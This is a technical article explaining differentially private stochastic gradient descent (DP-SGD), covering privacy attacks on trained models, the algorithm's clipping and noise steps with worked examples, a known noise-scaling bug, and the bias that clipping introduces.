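# DP-SGD: the 2016 method for training neural networks with differential privacy

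## Background: gradient training and differential privacy

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is a method for training neural networks that provably limits how much the trained network can reveal about any single training example. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for parameter values that fit the data. During this search, DP-SGD caps each example's influence on every adjustment of the parameters and adds random noise to the adjustment before applying it. A separate calculation tracks the total privacy loss during training. Abadi, McMahan and five colleagues at Google and OpenAI gave the method its standard form in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016).

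### What a trained model can reveal

Ordinary training does nothing to stop a model from storing parts of its data. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart attacked face-recognition models that return a name and a confidence score. Given only a person's name, they searched for the image that the model matched to that name with the highest confidence, and obtained a recognisable face. They then asked online workers to pick the person out of a line-up. For a softmax classifier, the simplest of the three models they tried, the most skilled workers chose correctly close to 95% of the time. Workers did worse with the other two models, but still far better than guessing.

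*Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models* (2020) describes the attack as reconstructing a typical member of a class, not as inferring an unknown attribute of a known individual. A face model has one class per person, so the reconstruction resembles a specific person, though it isn't exactly a training photograph. The same attack on a model that classifies handwritten digits would produce an average-looking 3 that isn't any one person's handwriting.

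Much simpler models can leak whole records. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, give the example of a median, which is typically one of the data points, so publishing it reveals someone's value. They also cite the support vector machine, a classical classifier whose solution is usually given as a list of exact training points.

Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a face model using only its answers to their queries. Abadi and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker who can read every parameter, because models may be stored on mobile phones. A model on the phone answers quickly, uses little power and spares the user from sending data to a server, but anyone who holds the phone can read its parameters. This attacker also knows exactly how the model was trained and may control some or all of the training data except the protected record,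 which is a real possibility when the data are crowdsourced. In a 2017 review, *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems*, Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues noted that protecting against this attacker also protects against the weaker one, since anyone with the parameters can run the model. They chose to defend against membership tests, which try to determine whether a given record was in the training data, because extracting a record seems harder than testing for it.

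### Training by gradient descent

The loss ℓ(θ, x) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on example x, and training tries to make the average loss over all N examples small. The gradient of the loss, written ∇ℓ(θ, x), has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. A small step in the direction opposite the gradient therefore lowers the loss.

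Computing the gradient over the whole dataset for every step would be slow. Mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random group B of examples and updates the parameters by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \cdot \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x \in B} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, x)$$

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. A run repeats this thousands of times, and each stretch of steps that processes N examples makes up one epoch.

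Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and predicts θx for an input x. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient on an example (x, y) is (θx − y)x. At θ = 1, the example (2, 4) gives a gradient of −4 and the example (1, 1) gives 0. The average is −2, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter moves from 1 to 1.2. An attacker who sees both values of θ and supplied the example (1, 1) can work backwards to the other example's gradient of −4 and conclude that (x − y)x = −4 for that example. This narrows the possible examples from the whole plane to a curve.

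Some models, such as linear regression, have a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, so every local minimum is equally low. The loss of a neural network with several layers is generally not convex. Practitioners therefore accept parameters that work well enough, and there is little theory to predict which parameters training will reach.

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, compares what a procedure would do on two nearly identical datasets. Abadi and colleagues count two datasets as adjacent if one contains a single example that the other lacks and they agree on everything else. Bassily and colleagues instead replace one example by another, a choice that affects the numbers. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of adjacent datasets d and d′ and every set S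 of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

The inequality must also hold with d and d′ exchanged, so it limits the ratio of the two probabilities in both directions. When M is a training run, the output is the full set of trained parameters. With an ε of 0.1, the presence of one example can raise the probability of any outcome by up to about 10%. The limit is a factor of 2.7 with an ε of 1, and nearly 3,000 with an ε of 8.

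An old survey technique satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0. Each respondent to an embarrassing yes-or-no question tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, the respondent tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The respondent therefore replies "yes" with probability 3/4 if the true answer is yes and 1/4 if it is no. Changing the true answer changes the probability of either reply by at most a factor of 3, so ε = ln 3, about 1.1.

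The allowance δ has to be very small. A procedure that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. Yet on N = 60,000 records with δ = 1/60,000, it exposes one person on average. For this reason Abadi and colleagues want δ below 1/N. Bassily and colleagues want δ far below 1/N and ε under 1.

### Sensitivity and Gaussian noise

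The usual way to make a calculation private is to add noise in proportion to the effect that one example can have on it. The sensitivity S of a function f is the largest distance between f(d) and f(d′) over all adjacent pairs; for vectors such as gradients, the distance is the ordinary Euclidean one. A count of patients with diabetes has sensitivity 1, because adding or removing one patient changes it by at most 1. The Gaussian mechanism releases

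$$M(d) = f(d) + \mathcal{N}(0, S^2\sigma^2 I)$$

that is, the true value plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation Sσ in every coordinate. The number σ is the noise multiplier. The classical theorem guarantees (ε, δ)-differential privacy for ε below 1 if σ is at least √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. (Abadi and colleagues print the equivalent condition on δ with a constant of 4/5. Their own formula for σ implies 5/4.)

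With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the theorem requires σ ≈ 9.7. A hospital that finds 2,000 diabetics would publish a count that is typically off by about ten, or half a percent. A health service that finds 200,000 would add the same amount of noise, but its error would be only about 0.005%, which is why differential privacy suits large datasets.

The condition that ε stay below 1 is easy to overlook. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, proved that for large ε the noise must be at least S/√(2ε), which shrinks more slowly than the classical formula does. At δ = 10⁻⁵ the formula therefore certainly prescribes too little noise once ε passes about 47. A literature review in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) turned up many papers that had used the formula at values where it fails. Balle and Wang replaced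 it with an exact condition, in which Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and σ is again in units of S:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1}{2\sigma} - \varepsilon\sigma\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma} - \varepsilon\sigma\right) \le \delta$$

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives σ ≈ 3.73, while the classical formula gives 4.84. The classical formula adds more noise than necessary at small ε and too little at very large ε. DP-SGD does not use it to compute the final ε, but it was the standard way to think about a single noisy step in 2016.

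### Repeated use and further processing

Training uses the same data thousands of times, and each use adds to the privacy loss. The basic composition theorem bounds the total loss. If an analyst runs k procedures on the same data and the i-th satisfies (εᵢ, δᵢ)-differential privacy, the combination satisfies (Σεᵢ, Σδᵢ)-differential privacy. The theorem still holds when each procedure depends on earlier outputs, as in SGD, which computes each gradient at the parameters from the previous step.

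Over a long training run, adding up the ε and δ of every step gives a guarantee too weak to be useful. For example, ten thousand steps at ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹ each add up to ε = 500 and δ = 10⁻⁵. By 2010 there were tighter composition theorems, in which ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

Further processing of a private output, by contrast, does not weaken its privacy guarantee. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and g is any function that does not use the data again, then g applied to the output of M is also (ε, δ)-differentially private. This is because g's output lands in a set S exactly when M's output lands in the set T of values that g maps into S, and the inequality already holds for T. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, list this immunity to post-processing as a basic property of the definition, alongside composition.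 It solves the problem of the phone. Once the parameters are private, their owner can compress or publish the model, and an attacker can query it any number of times, without changing ε or δ.

One way to make training private is to train normally and add noise to the final parameters, but this requires a bound on how far one example can move them. Such bounds exist for strongly convex losses, which curve upward at some minimum rate everywhere. Wu, Li and colleagues (2016) worked on convex models of this general kind in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, at the same time as the DP-SGD group. They reached 83% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. For deep networks nobody had a useful bound, and Abadi and colleagues judged that noise sized for the worst case would destroy the model. But the training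 data affect the parameters only through the gradients, so protecting the gradients is enough.

### Private training before 2016

The idea of adding noise to gradients was several years old by 2016. Bassily and colleagues credit Oliver Williams and Frank McSherry with the first study of gradient descent with noisy updates. In 2013 Shuang Song, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Anand Sarwate published a private form of SGD for convex problems, which split the dataset into small disjoint batches and added noise to each batch's gradient. Because each example was used in only one update, a full pass over the data weakened the privacy guarantee no more than a single step did. They found that batches of one example gave very erratic results and that moderately larger batches helped a great deal. But the method could make only one pass over the data. Bassily and colleagues showed that its error was at least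 on the order of √N, and that random, overlapping batches would have given a much tighter privacy guarantee for the same noise.

Their own algorithm uses that observation. At each step it draws one example at random, multiplies its gradient by N to estimate the gradient over the whole dataset, adds Gaussian noise, updates the parameters and projects them back into a bounded region. The random draw reduces the privacy loss of each step, because any particular example is usually absent, and a sharper composition theorem then bounds the total privacy loss over N² steps. The resulting excess training loss, summed over the dataset, is of order √p/ε for a model with p parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was larger by a factor of √N. They also proved that no private algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

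These results nearly settled the convex case, but they do not carry over to neural networks. The accuracy proof requires convexity, and the privacy proof requires a bound on the length of every gradient that is known before training starts. Deep networks have no such bound. The number of steps, N², is also impractical, since it comes to 3.6 billion for the 60,000 images of MNIST.

In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2015), Shokri and Shmatikov trained deep networks in a setting where several parties, such as hospitals, want a joint model without pooling their records. Each participant trains on local data and uploads a selected fraction of the resulting parameter changes to a shared server, from which the others download. Without added noise, participants who shared 10% of their parameter changes reached 99.14% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.17% for training on the pooled data and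 93.16% for a participant training alone.

To limit what the uploads reveal, Shokri and Shmatikov truncated each value to a fixed range [−γ, γ] and added noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. They divided the privacy budget ε for an epoch equally among the c values that a participant may upload, and plotted accuracy against ε/c, the budget per parameter, which is much smaller than the total. Their convolutional network for MNIST had 105,506 parameters, so a participant who uploads a tenth of them at a budget of 0.1 each uses a total of about 1,055 per epoch. Abadi and colleagues put the total for each participant on MNIST at more than several thousand. Since ε is only an upper limit on the leakage, the actual leakage may be much smaller, but an ε that large gives practically no privacy guarantee.

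Later attacks raised concerns about sharing gradients in general. *Deep Models Under the GAN* describes an attack in which a malicious participant trains a generative network during joint training to imitate the other participants' private data. According to the paper, the attack works against any collaborative scheme of this type, including those with differentially private uploads. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images and text from gradients. Shokri and Shmatikov expected that their own scheme would need much less noise if it bounded the norm of the whole gradient instead of each entry separately, but they left that change to future work.

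DP-SGD bounds the norm of each example's gradient. According to Abadi and colleagues, earlier work had obtained strong guarantees for convex models with few parameters, or had trained complex networks at a very large privacy loss. They trained non-convex networks with several layers and between tens of thousands and millions of parameters, and reported a "single-digit" ε for the whole model. That is a loose budget by the standard of Bassily and colleagues, who wanted ε below 1, but it is hundreds of times smaller than the earlier totals for complex networks. Much of the improvement came from the moments accountant, their new method for adding up the privacy loss of the training steps. For the same noise and number of steps, the best earlier composition theorem gave an ε seven to ten times as large in the two cases they worked out.

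## One training step, from gradients to noisy update

### Why the noise goes into the gradients

Adding noise once, to the finished parameters, would leave the training procedure unchanged, but it requires a useful bound on how much one example can influence those parameters, and deep networks lack one. An example's influence spreads as training goes on. If one example is missing from the data, the first step that would have used it ends at slightly different parameters, and every later gradient, including those of the other examples, is computed at a slightly different point. Over thousands of steps on a non-convex loss, the runs with and without the example may end close together or far apart.

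The practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) describes another family of methods, which add noise to the loss function and then minimise it as usual. Both approaches can reach an ε of at most 1 with little loss of accuracy, but they rely on a convex loss and generally on training that reaches the global minimum, and deep networks usually meet neither condition.

DP-SGD makes each step private on its own. Each step starts from parameters that already contain noise, so they can be treated as public. With those parameters fixed, an example can affect the update only through its own gradient. It can affect other examples' gradients in later steps, but only through the noisy updates. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues show in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) that, with Gaussian noise, a procedure that chooses each step's parameters from earlier noisy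 outputs has the same privacy guarantee as one whose parameters are all fixed in advance. They caution that this does not hold for every kind of noise.

### The algorithm

Abadi and colleagues set out the method as Algorithm 1. Its inputs are the N examples, the loss, a learning rate η for each step, the noise multiplier σ, the lot size L and the clipping norm C. Starting from random parameters, it repeats these operations T times:

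1. Form a lot by including each of the N examples with probability L/N.
2. For each example xᵢ in the lot, compute its own gradient, gᵢ = ∇ℓ(θₜ, xᵢ).
3. Clip each gradient to length at most C:

$$\bar{g}_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)}$$

4. Sum the clipped gradients, add one draw of Gaussian noise and divide by L:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_i \bar{g}_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

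5. Take a step against the result: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ g̃.

The output is the final parameters and the total (ε, δ), which an accounting method computes from σ, L/N and T. In the third operation, ‖gᵢ‖ is the Euclidean length of the gradient. A gradient of length C or less is divided by 1, so it doesn't change. A longer one is scaled down to length C and keeps its direction.

A lot can be split into batches, the groups of examples that a computer processes at once. A machine with little memory can process a lot of 600 examples as ten batches of 60, keep a running sum of the clipped gradients, and add noise after the tenth batch. L is the expected size of a lot, because random sampling makes the size vary a little.

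Operations 3 and 4 also work on vectors other than gradients. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (McMahan, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) applies them to any vectors that training needs to average, such as accuracy measurements or the statistics that some networks use to rescale their inputs.

### A step worked by hand

Suppose that a model has two parameters, that the lot contains three examples, and that C = 2. Clipping gives:

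| Gradient | Length | Scaling factor | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 0.4 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−6, 8) | 10 | 0.2 | (−1.2, 1.6) |

The clipped gradients sum to (0.6, 4.0). With σ = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of σC = 2 in each coordinate, and a typical draw might be (1.4, −0.9). The noisy sum is then (2.0, 3.1), and dividing by 3 gives (0.67, 1.03). At a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters move by (−0.067, −0.103).

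Ordinary SGD would have used the unclipped average, (−0.8, 4.27), and moved the parameters by (0.08, −0.427). The two methods move the first parameter in opposite directions. Clipping alone causes this. The clipped average without noise is (0.2, 1.33), because clipping shortened the third gradient, the only one with a negative first entry, by four-fifths. This distortion is a bias, and it does not average out over repeated steps as the noise does.

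A different noise draw would have given a different update. The second coordinate of the clipped sum is two standard deviations above zero, so its noisy version is positive about 98% of the time. The first is only 0.3 standard deviations above zero, so its noisy version is positive about 62% of the time. Three examples are too few for this much noise. If the lot held 100 copies of each, the clipped sum would be (60, 400) and the noise would still have a standard deviation of 2.

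### Why the noise is σC in every coordinate

Removing the third example changes the clipped sum by (1.2, −1.6), which has length 2. No example can change the sum by more than C, so C is the sensitivity, and the Gaussian mechanism adds noise with standard deviation σC.

Clipping without noise would not be enough. An attacker who knows the other two clipped gradients could subtract them from (0.6, 4.0) and recover (−1.2, 1.6) exactly, which reveals the direction of the third gradient. In a 2019 tutorial on the method, Nicolas Papernot explains that when training is random, one can ask only how probable a set of parameters is, not which parameters the algorithm will choose on a given dataset. Differential privacy limits how much one example can change that probability.

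How well the noise protects an example depends only on σ. Pillutla and colleagues show that using one noisy output to tell the two datasets apart is no easier than telling whether a number was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean 1/σ, both with standard deviation 1. An attacker who knows everything else about the step and starts with even odds can guess correctly at most 69% of the time at σ = 1, and 55% at σ = 4. If the third gradient had kept its full length of 10 while the noise stayed at 2, the attacker would be right more than 99% of the time. These figures assume that the example is always in the lot if it is in the dataset. Random sampling makes the guess harder.

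The noise is equally large in every coordinate because a clipped gradient may point in any direction. This Gaussian noise has the same distribution along every direction, so in their proof Abadi and colleagues rotate the coordinates until the example's gradient lies along the first axis. The other coordinates then contain no information about the example, so the privacy calculation is one-dimensional. A given σ therefore gives the same ε however many parameters the model has.

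Measuring the noise in units of C is also convenient, because doubling C doubles the noise and leaves ε unchanged. According to *How to DP-fy ML*, values of σ carry over fairly well between datasets and models, whereas the best C varies. Some papers instead report the absolute standard deviation, σC. Entering it into a privacy calculator as σ gives the wrong ε unless C = 1. For example, an absolute standard deviation of 4 with C = 4 is a noise multiplier of 1, so entering 4 would greatly overstate the privacy.

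The noise must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew the draw (1.4, −0.9) could subtract it. Computers usually generate such numbers from a short random seed. McMahan and colleagues regard a cryptographically secure generator as adequate, although the guarantee then holds only against attackers with limited computing power. They left open how to build a version of DP-SGD that provably accounts for floating-point rounding.

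### Adding it once

The first version of the 2016 paper, posted in July, printed the noise inside the sum:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_i \left(\bar{g}_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Read literally, this adds a separate noise draw for each of the L examples. Because independent draws partly cancel, the noise in the sum is √L times as large as a single draw, or about 24 times for a lot of 600. Implementing it this way would not harm privacy, since the noise exceeds what the proof requires, but it would make the model far less accurate.

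The October 2016 version moves the noise outside the sum, as in Algorithm 1 above. This matches the privacy proof, whose key lemma is about the sum of the sampled, clipped vectors plus a single draw of noise. The July formula was therefore probably a slip in notation.

The slip still appears in recent papers. *Lap2* (Mohammady, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes DP-SGD as adding full-size noise to each clipped gradient and then averaging. *DP-MacAdam* (2026) adds the noise once, to the average, but describes this as equivalent to adding noise of standard deviation σ to every gradient. If the noise is drawn independently for each gradient, the two are not equivalent, because the variance is larger by a factor of the batch size. They match if each example's noise has a standard deviation of σC/√L.

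In a forum thread titled *Why divide noise with batch size?*, someone asked why Opacus, a privacy library for PyTorch, shrinks the noise it adds to the average gradient. DP-SGD adds noise with standard deviation σC to the sum of the gradients, and turning that sum into an average divides both the gradients and the noise by the batch size.

That division is correct only if clipping came before averaging. Many programs average the loss over the batch first, so each example's gradient is already divided by the batch size. After these smaller gradients are clipped to C, one example can still change their sum by up to C, so noise with standard deviation σC/L is too small by a factor of L. In the worked example, dividing first gives (1, 1.33), (0.2, 0.27) and (−2, 2.67). Only the last is longer than 2, and clipping changes it to (−1.2, 1.6). One example can change the sum by up to 2, but the noise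 has a standard deviation of only 0.67.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, found this error in the published code of a variant of DP-SGD. Its developers had reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.21, about thirty times better than the state of the art. Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabelled image, then used each model's loss on that image to guess whether training had included it. They correctly flagged 4.9% of the models trained on the image and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the others. These rates are possible only if ε is above 2.79. The noise was too small by a factor of the batch size, 4,096. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise. Tramèr and colleagues note that the correct amount makes the model much less accurate.

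They also propose a quick check of the batch gradient's length. If one example can change the gradient by at most s, a batch of B examples cannot produce one longer than B × s. The faulty version of the worked example fails this check, because its claimed s of 0.67 allows a length of at most 2 but its three gradients sum to (0, 3.2). Passing the check doesn't prove the code is correct, since gradients that point in different directions may cancel. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) tested the same error with a newer attack, which exposed the violation at every claimed privacy level. An earlier attack did so only when the claimed ε was small.

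### How large the noise is

For MNIST, Abadi and colleagues used a network with 60 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs. Including biases, it has 61,000 parameters in the first layer and 10,010 in the second, 71,010 in total. They used L = 600, C = 4 and three noise levels, of which σ = 4 was the middle. They clipped each layer separately, but this example uses a single clip over the whole network to keep the arithmetic simple.

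The noise on the sum has a standard deviation of 16 per coordinate, or about 0.027 after division by 600. Independent noise of standard deviation s in each of p coordinates has a total length of about s√p, which here is (16/600) × √71,010 ≈ 7.1. The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 4, which it can reach only if all 600 point the same way. Each update therefore contains more noise than gradient, usually by a wide margin.

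Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, measured both lengths for a larger image classifier. They trained it at ε = 4 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Averaged over the first epoch, the results were:

| Batch size | σ | Gradient length | Noise length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
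| 256 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 5.71 | 0.06 |
| 1,024 | 1.38 | 0.57 | 2.23 | 0.25 |
| 4,096 | 2.49 | 1.76 | 1.01 | 1.75 |

The noise column matches the formula for C = 1 and the network's roughly 2.7 million parameters. The gradient column is doubtful, because an average of gradients clipped to length 1 cannot have length 1.76. The last ratio is probably too high, and under a single clip it could not exceed about 1. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the ratio was 0.20 even at the largest batch size.

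### Why training still works

The total length of the noise is a misleading measure of the harm it does, because the noise is spread over all 71,010 directions. Its component along any one direction, including that of the gradient, is only about 0.027. If the averaged gradient has a length of 0.5, it is about 19 times as large as the noise along its direction. The rest of the noise moves the parameters perpendicular to the gradient.

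Sideways movement matters only where the loss curves. For a small step, with s the noise per coordinate, g the averaged gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the expected change in the loss is approximately

$$-\eta\|g\|^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(g^\top H g + s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)\right)$$

The first term is the progress, and the term with s² is the increase in loss caused by the noise. The trace tr(H) adds up the curvature over all directions, so noise in flat directions adds nothing to this increase. Halving the learning rate halves the progress but cuts the noise term to a quarter. For simplicity, the formula ignores the bias from clipping.

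Gradients and noise also add up differently over many steps. The final parameters are the starting point minus the sum of all the updates. If successive gradients share a common direction, their sum grows in proportion to the number of steps T, while the sum of independent noise draws grows only with √T. Suppose the MNIST gradients keep a common component of length 0.5. The accumulated noise, 7.1√T, is longer than the accumulated gradient, 0.5T, until about step 200, which is two epochs. By step 10,000 the gradient part is 5,000 long and the noise part about 710, before multiplying by the learning rate. Real gradients turn and shrink during training, so the advantage is smaller, but wherever the loss curves upwards, later gradients pull the parameters back from earlier noise. Pillutla and colleagues describe some newer methods that correlate the draws so that later noise cancels part of the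 earlier noise.

Simulations by Shanmugam and colleagues support this picture. They compared the strongest direction of a layer's gradient matrix before and after adding noise. Even at a batch size of 256, where the noise was about 17 times as long as the gradient, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical. At batch sizes of 1,024 and above, the similarity was at least 0.99.

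### Larger lots and larger networks

Since the noise on the average is σC/L, doubling the lot size halves it. On MNIST, a lot of 1,200 would reduce the total length of the noise vector from 7.1 to about 3.6. But each example would then enter twice as many lots over the same number of steps, which increases the privacy loss. A fair comparison holds ε and the number of epochs fixed, which means fewer steps and a larger σ.

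As a rule of thumb, σ must then grow with the square root of the lot size. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) uses this rule to compare k steps on small lots with one step on a lot k times as large, with k times the learning rate and √k times the σ. The total noise is the same in both cases, and so is the total gradient if the gradient barely changes over the k steps. By this reasoning, the lot size would hardly matter.

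σ can grow more slowly than the rule suggests. In the CIFAR-10 measurements, the batch size rose by a factor of 16 and σ by a factor of 2.8, less than the factor of 4 the rule gives. If the number of epochs was the same, the larger batches add about 30% less noise over the whole run. McMahan and colleagues generally prefer larger samples to more noise or tighter clipping when the dataset is large and the extra computation is feasible. Lot size cannot grow indefinitely, since a run with very few steps may end before the model is well trained. In the MNIST tests, lots of moderate size did best.

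The noise added to each coordinate does not depend on the number of parameters, p, so the total length of the noise grows with √p, while the limit on the gradient's length stays at C. Abadi and colleagues reduced each MNIST image from 784 pixels to 60 numbers before training. With all 784 inputs, the same network would have about 795,000 parameters, and the noise would be about 24 long instead of 7.1. How much the longer noise reduces accuracy depends on how many of the added directions the loss curves along. In the MNIST tests, widening the hidden layer did not reduce accuracy.

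## Clipping each example's gradient

Before summing the gradients in a lot, DP-SGD replaces each per-example gradient g with

$$\mathrm{clip}(g) = \frac{g}{\max(1, \|g\|/C)}$$

Clipping moves an example's gradient g to the nearest point of a ball of radius C centred on zero. The privacy guarantee depends on clipping, which also causes a good part of the method's loss of accuracy.

### The limit on one example's influence

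Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C to length C and leaves the others unchanged.

At fixed parameters, removing one example x from a lot changes the sum of clipped gradients by exactly clip(gₓ), whose length is at most C. The other examples' contributions stay the same, because clipping uses only each example's own gradient and the constant C. The limit of C doesn't depend on the network or the loss, so it holds even if an attacker designs x to produce an enormous gradient.

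The argument would fail if an example's scaling factor depended on the other examples. *Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) derives the factors that would best align the clipped sum with the true one. These factors scale every gradient that has a positive dot product with the true sum to length C and drop the rest. But they depend on the sum of all the gradients, so removing one example could change many other factors and move the clipped sum by much more than C.

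The limit of C also assumes that adjacent datasets differ by adding or removing an example. If one example replaces another, the sum changes by the difference of two clipped gradients, which can be as long as 2C if they point in opposite directions. *Differentially Private Coordinate Descent for Composite Empirical Risk Minimization* (2021) gives the sensitivity as 2C for this reason. Noise of standard deviation σC then gives only as much protection as a noise multiplier of σ/2.

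### Clipping the average

Ordinary training often clips gradients too, but for stability. It averages the gradients over the batch and shortens the average if it is too long, so that one bad batch can't change the parameters too much. Abadi and colleagues remark that this is usually enough when privacy is not the aim.

Clipping only the average gradient does not limit each example's contribution to that average. Suppose a model has one parameter, and in a lot of 600 examples, 599 have a gradient of 1 and one has a gradient of −1,000,000. The average is about −1,666, which clipping at 1 turns into −1. Without that one example the average would be 1, so the example reverses the update. Clipping each gradient before dividing the sum by 600 reduces the example's effect to a change from 0.998 to 0.997. Hiding the change of 2 that clipping the average allows would take 1,200 times as much noise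 as hiding this change of 1/600.

### Clipping layer by layer

Algorithm 1 treats the gradient as a single vector, but Abadi and colleagues clipped each layer's part separately, which allows a different threshold for each layer. If a network has k layers and each part keeps a length of at most C, the squares of the lengths add up, and the whole gradient can be as long as

$$\sqrt{C^2 + \dots + C^2} = C\sqrt{k}$$

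If each of k layers is clipped to a threshold C, their combined sensitivity is C√k. For example, two layers with a threshold of 4 each have a combined sensitivity of 5.7. The noise must then grow by a factor of √k, or the privacy accounting must count every layer separately. Setting each layer's threshold to C/√k brings the combined sensitivity back to C. When the thresholds differ, the combined sensitivity is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a layer with long gradients can have a higher threshold. Abadi and colleagues found that the last layer's gradients in their CIFAR-10 network were about twice as long as the others, and they kept the thresholds in that ratio.

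Clipping each layer's part of the gradient separately can change the direction of a single example's gradient. If the two layers' parts have lengths 3 and 0.5 and each threshold is 1, the parts become 1 and 0.5, so their ratio falls from 6 to 1 to 2 to 1. Clipping the whole gradient would have preserved the ratio. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (2022) reports that fixed thresholds per layer reduced accuracy, and that thresholds that followed each layer's gradient lengths during training recovered it. The advantage of clipping by layer is that a program can clip each part as soon as it computes it.

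### Why clipped training can settle in the wrong place

Clipping biases the average gradient, as in the earlier worked step, and this bias can change where training ends up even without added noise.

Clipping can make gradient descent settle at the wrong answer. For example, with the loss ½(θ − x)² and the data points 0, 0 and 9, the average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 3. The gradients θ − x there are 3, 3 and −6, which sum to zero. Clipping at C = 1 turns them into 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 1, so gradient descent moves θ down. It stops at θ = 0.5, where the gradients are 0.5, 0.5 and −8.5 and clipping turns the last into −1. The average loss there is 12.1, compared with 9 at θ = 3. For any C up to 6, θ settles at C/2. Reaching θ = 3 therefore requires C to be at least 6, the length of the longest gradient there, which means at least six times as much noise as C = 1.

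In this example, clipping amounts to training on a different loss. Within a distance C of a data point, the loss is still ½(θ − x)². Farther away, it is a straight line, C|θ − x| − ½C², whose slope has magnitude C. This is the Huber loss, which statisticians use to limit the influence of outliers. At θ = 0.5, the point at 9 affects the gradient no more than a point at 1.5 would. As C shrinks, the solution moves from the mean of the data towards their median, which is 0.

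Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, credit Song, Thakkar and Thakurta with proving this equivalence for generalised linear problems, which include linear and logistic regression. The clipped gradients of a deep network are generally not the gradients of any loss, so there is no such simple description of what its training minimises.

Clipping can also stall training. Chen and colleagues give the example of two data points, −3 and 3, with C = 1. The best θ is 0, but at every θ between −2 and 2 the clipped gradients are 1 and −1, which cancel. Clipped gradient descent stops as soon as it enters that interval, and only the added noise moves DP-SGD within it. Bu and colleagues call such an interval a "lazy region".

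### When the bias is small

The bias in these examples could mean that DP-SGD has no reason to converge to a good model, yet in practice it often works with a small C. Chen and colleagues explain this by the symmetry of the gradients. Write each example's gradient as the average gradient ḡ plus a deviation ξ, and suppose that every deviation ξ is exactly as common as −ξ. Of the paired gradients ḡ + ξ and ḡ − ξ, at most one points against ḡ, and it is never the longer of the two. Clipping therefore never leaves the opposing gradient longer than its partner, and the partner points along ḡ at least as closely as the other points against it. On average, the clipped gradient can't point the wrong way. Their theorem gives a lower bound:

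$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle \bar g, \mathrm{clip}(\bar g + \xi)\rangle \;\ge\; P\,\|\bar g\|\,\min\!\left(\|\bar g\|, \tfrac{3}{4}C\right)$$

The left side is the expected agreement between the true and the clipped gradient, and P is the probability that a deviation is shorter than C/4.

The factor P matters as much as the symmetry. The data points −3 and 3 have symmetric deviations, all of length 3, so P = 0 at C = 1 and the theorem guarantees no progress. P may also be close to 0 when C is so small that clipping shortens nearly every gradient. Chen and colleagues argue that P need not shrink as the network grows, provided the lengths of the deviations stay moderate.

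When the examples' gradients deviate symmetrically from the true gradient, DP-SGD converges at the usual rate, of order √p/(Nε) for p parameters and N examples. Otherwise a bias term remains, which depends on how far the distribution is from a symmetric one. Asymmetry speeds up training when the excess deviations point along the true gradient.

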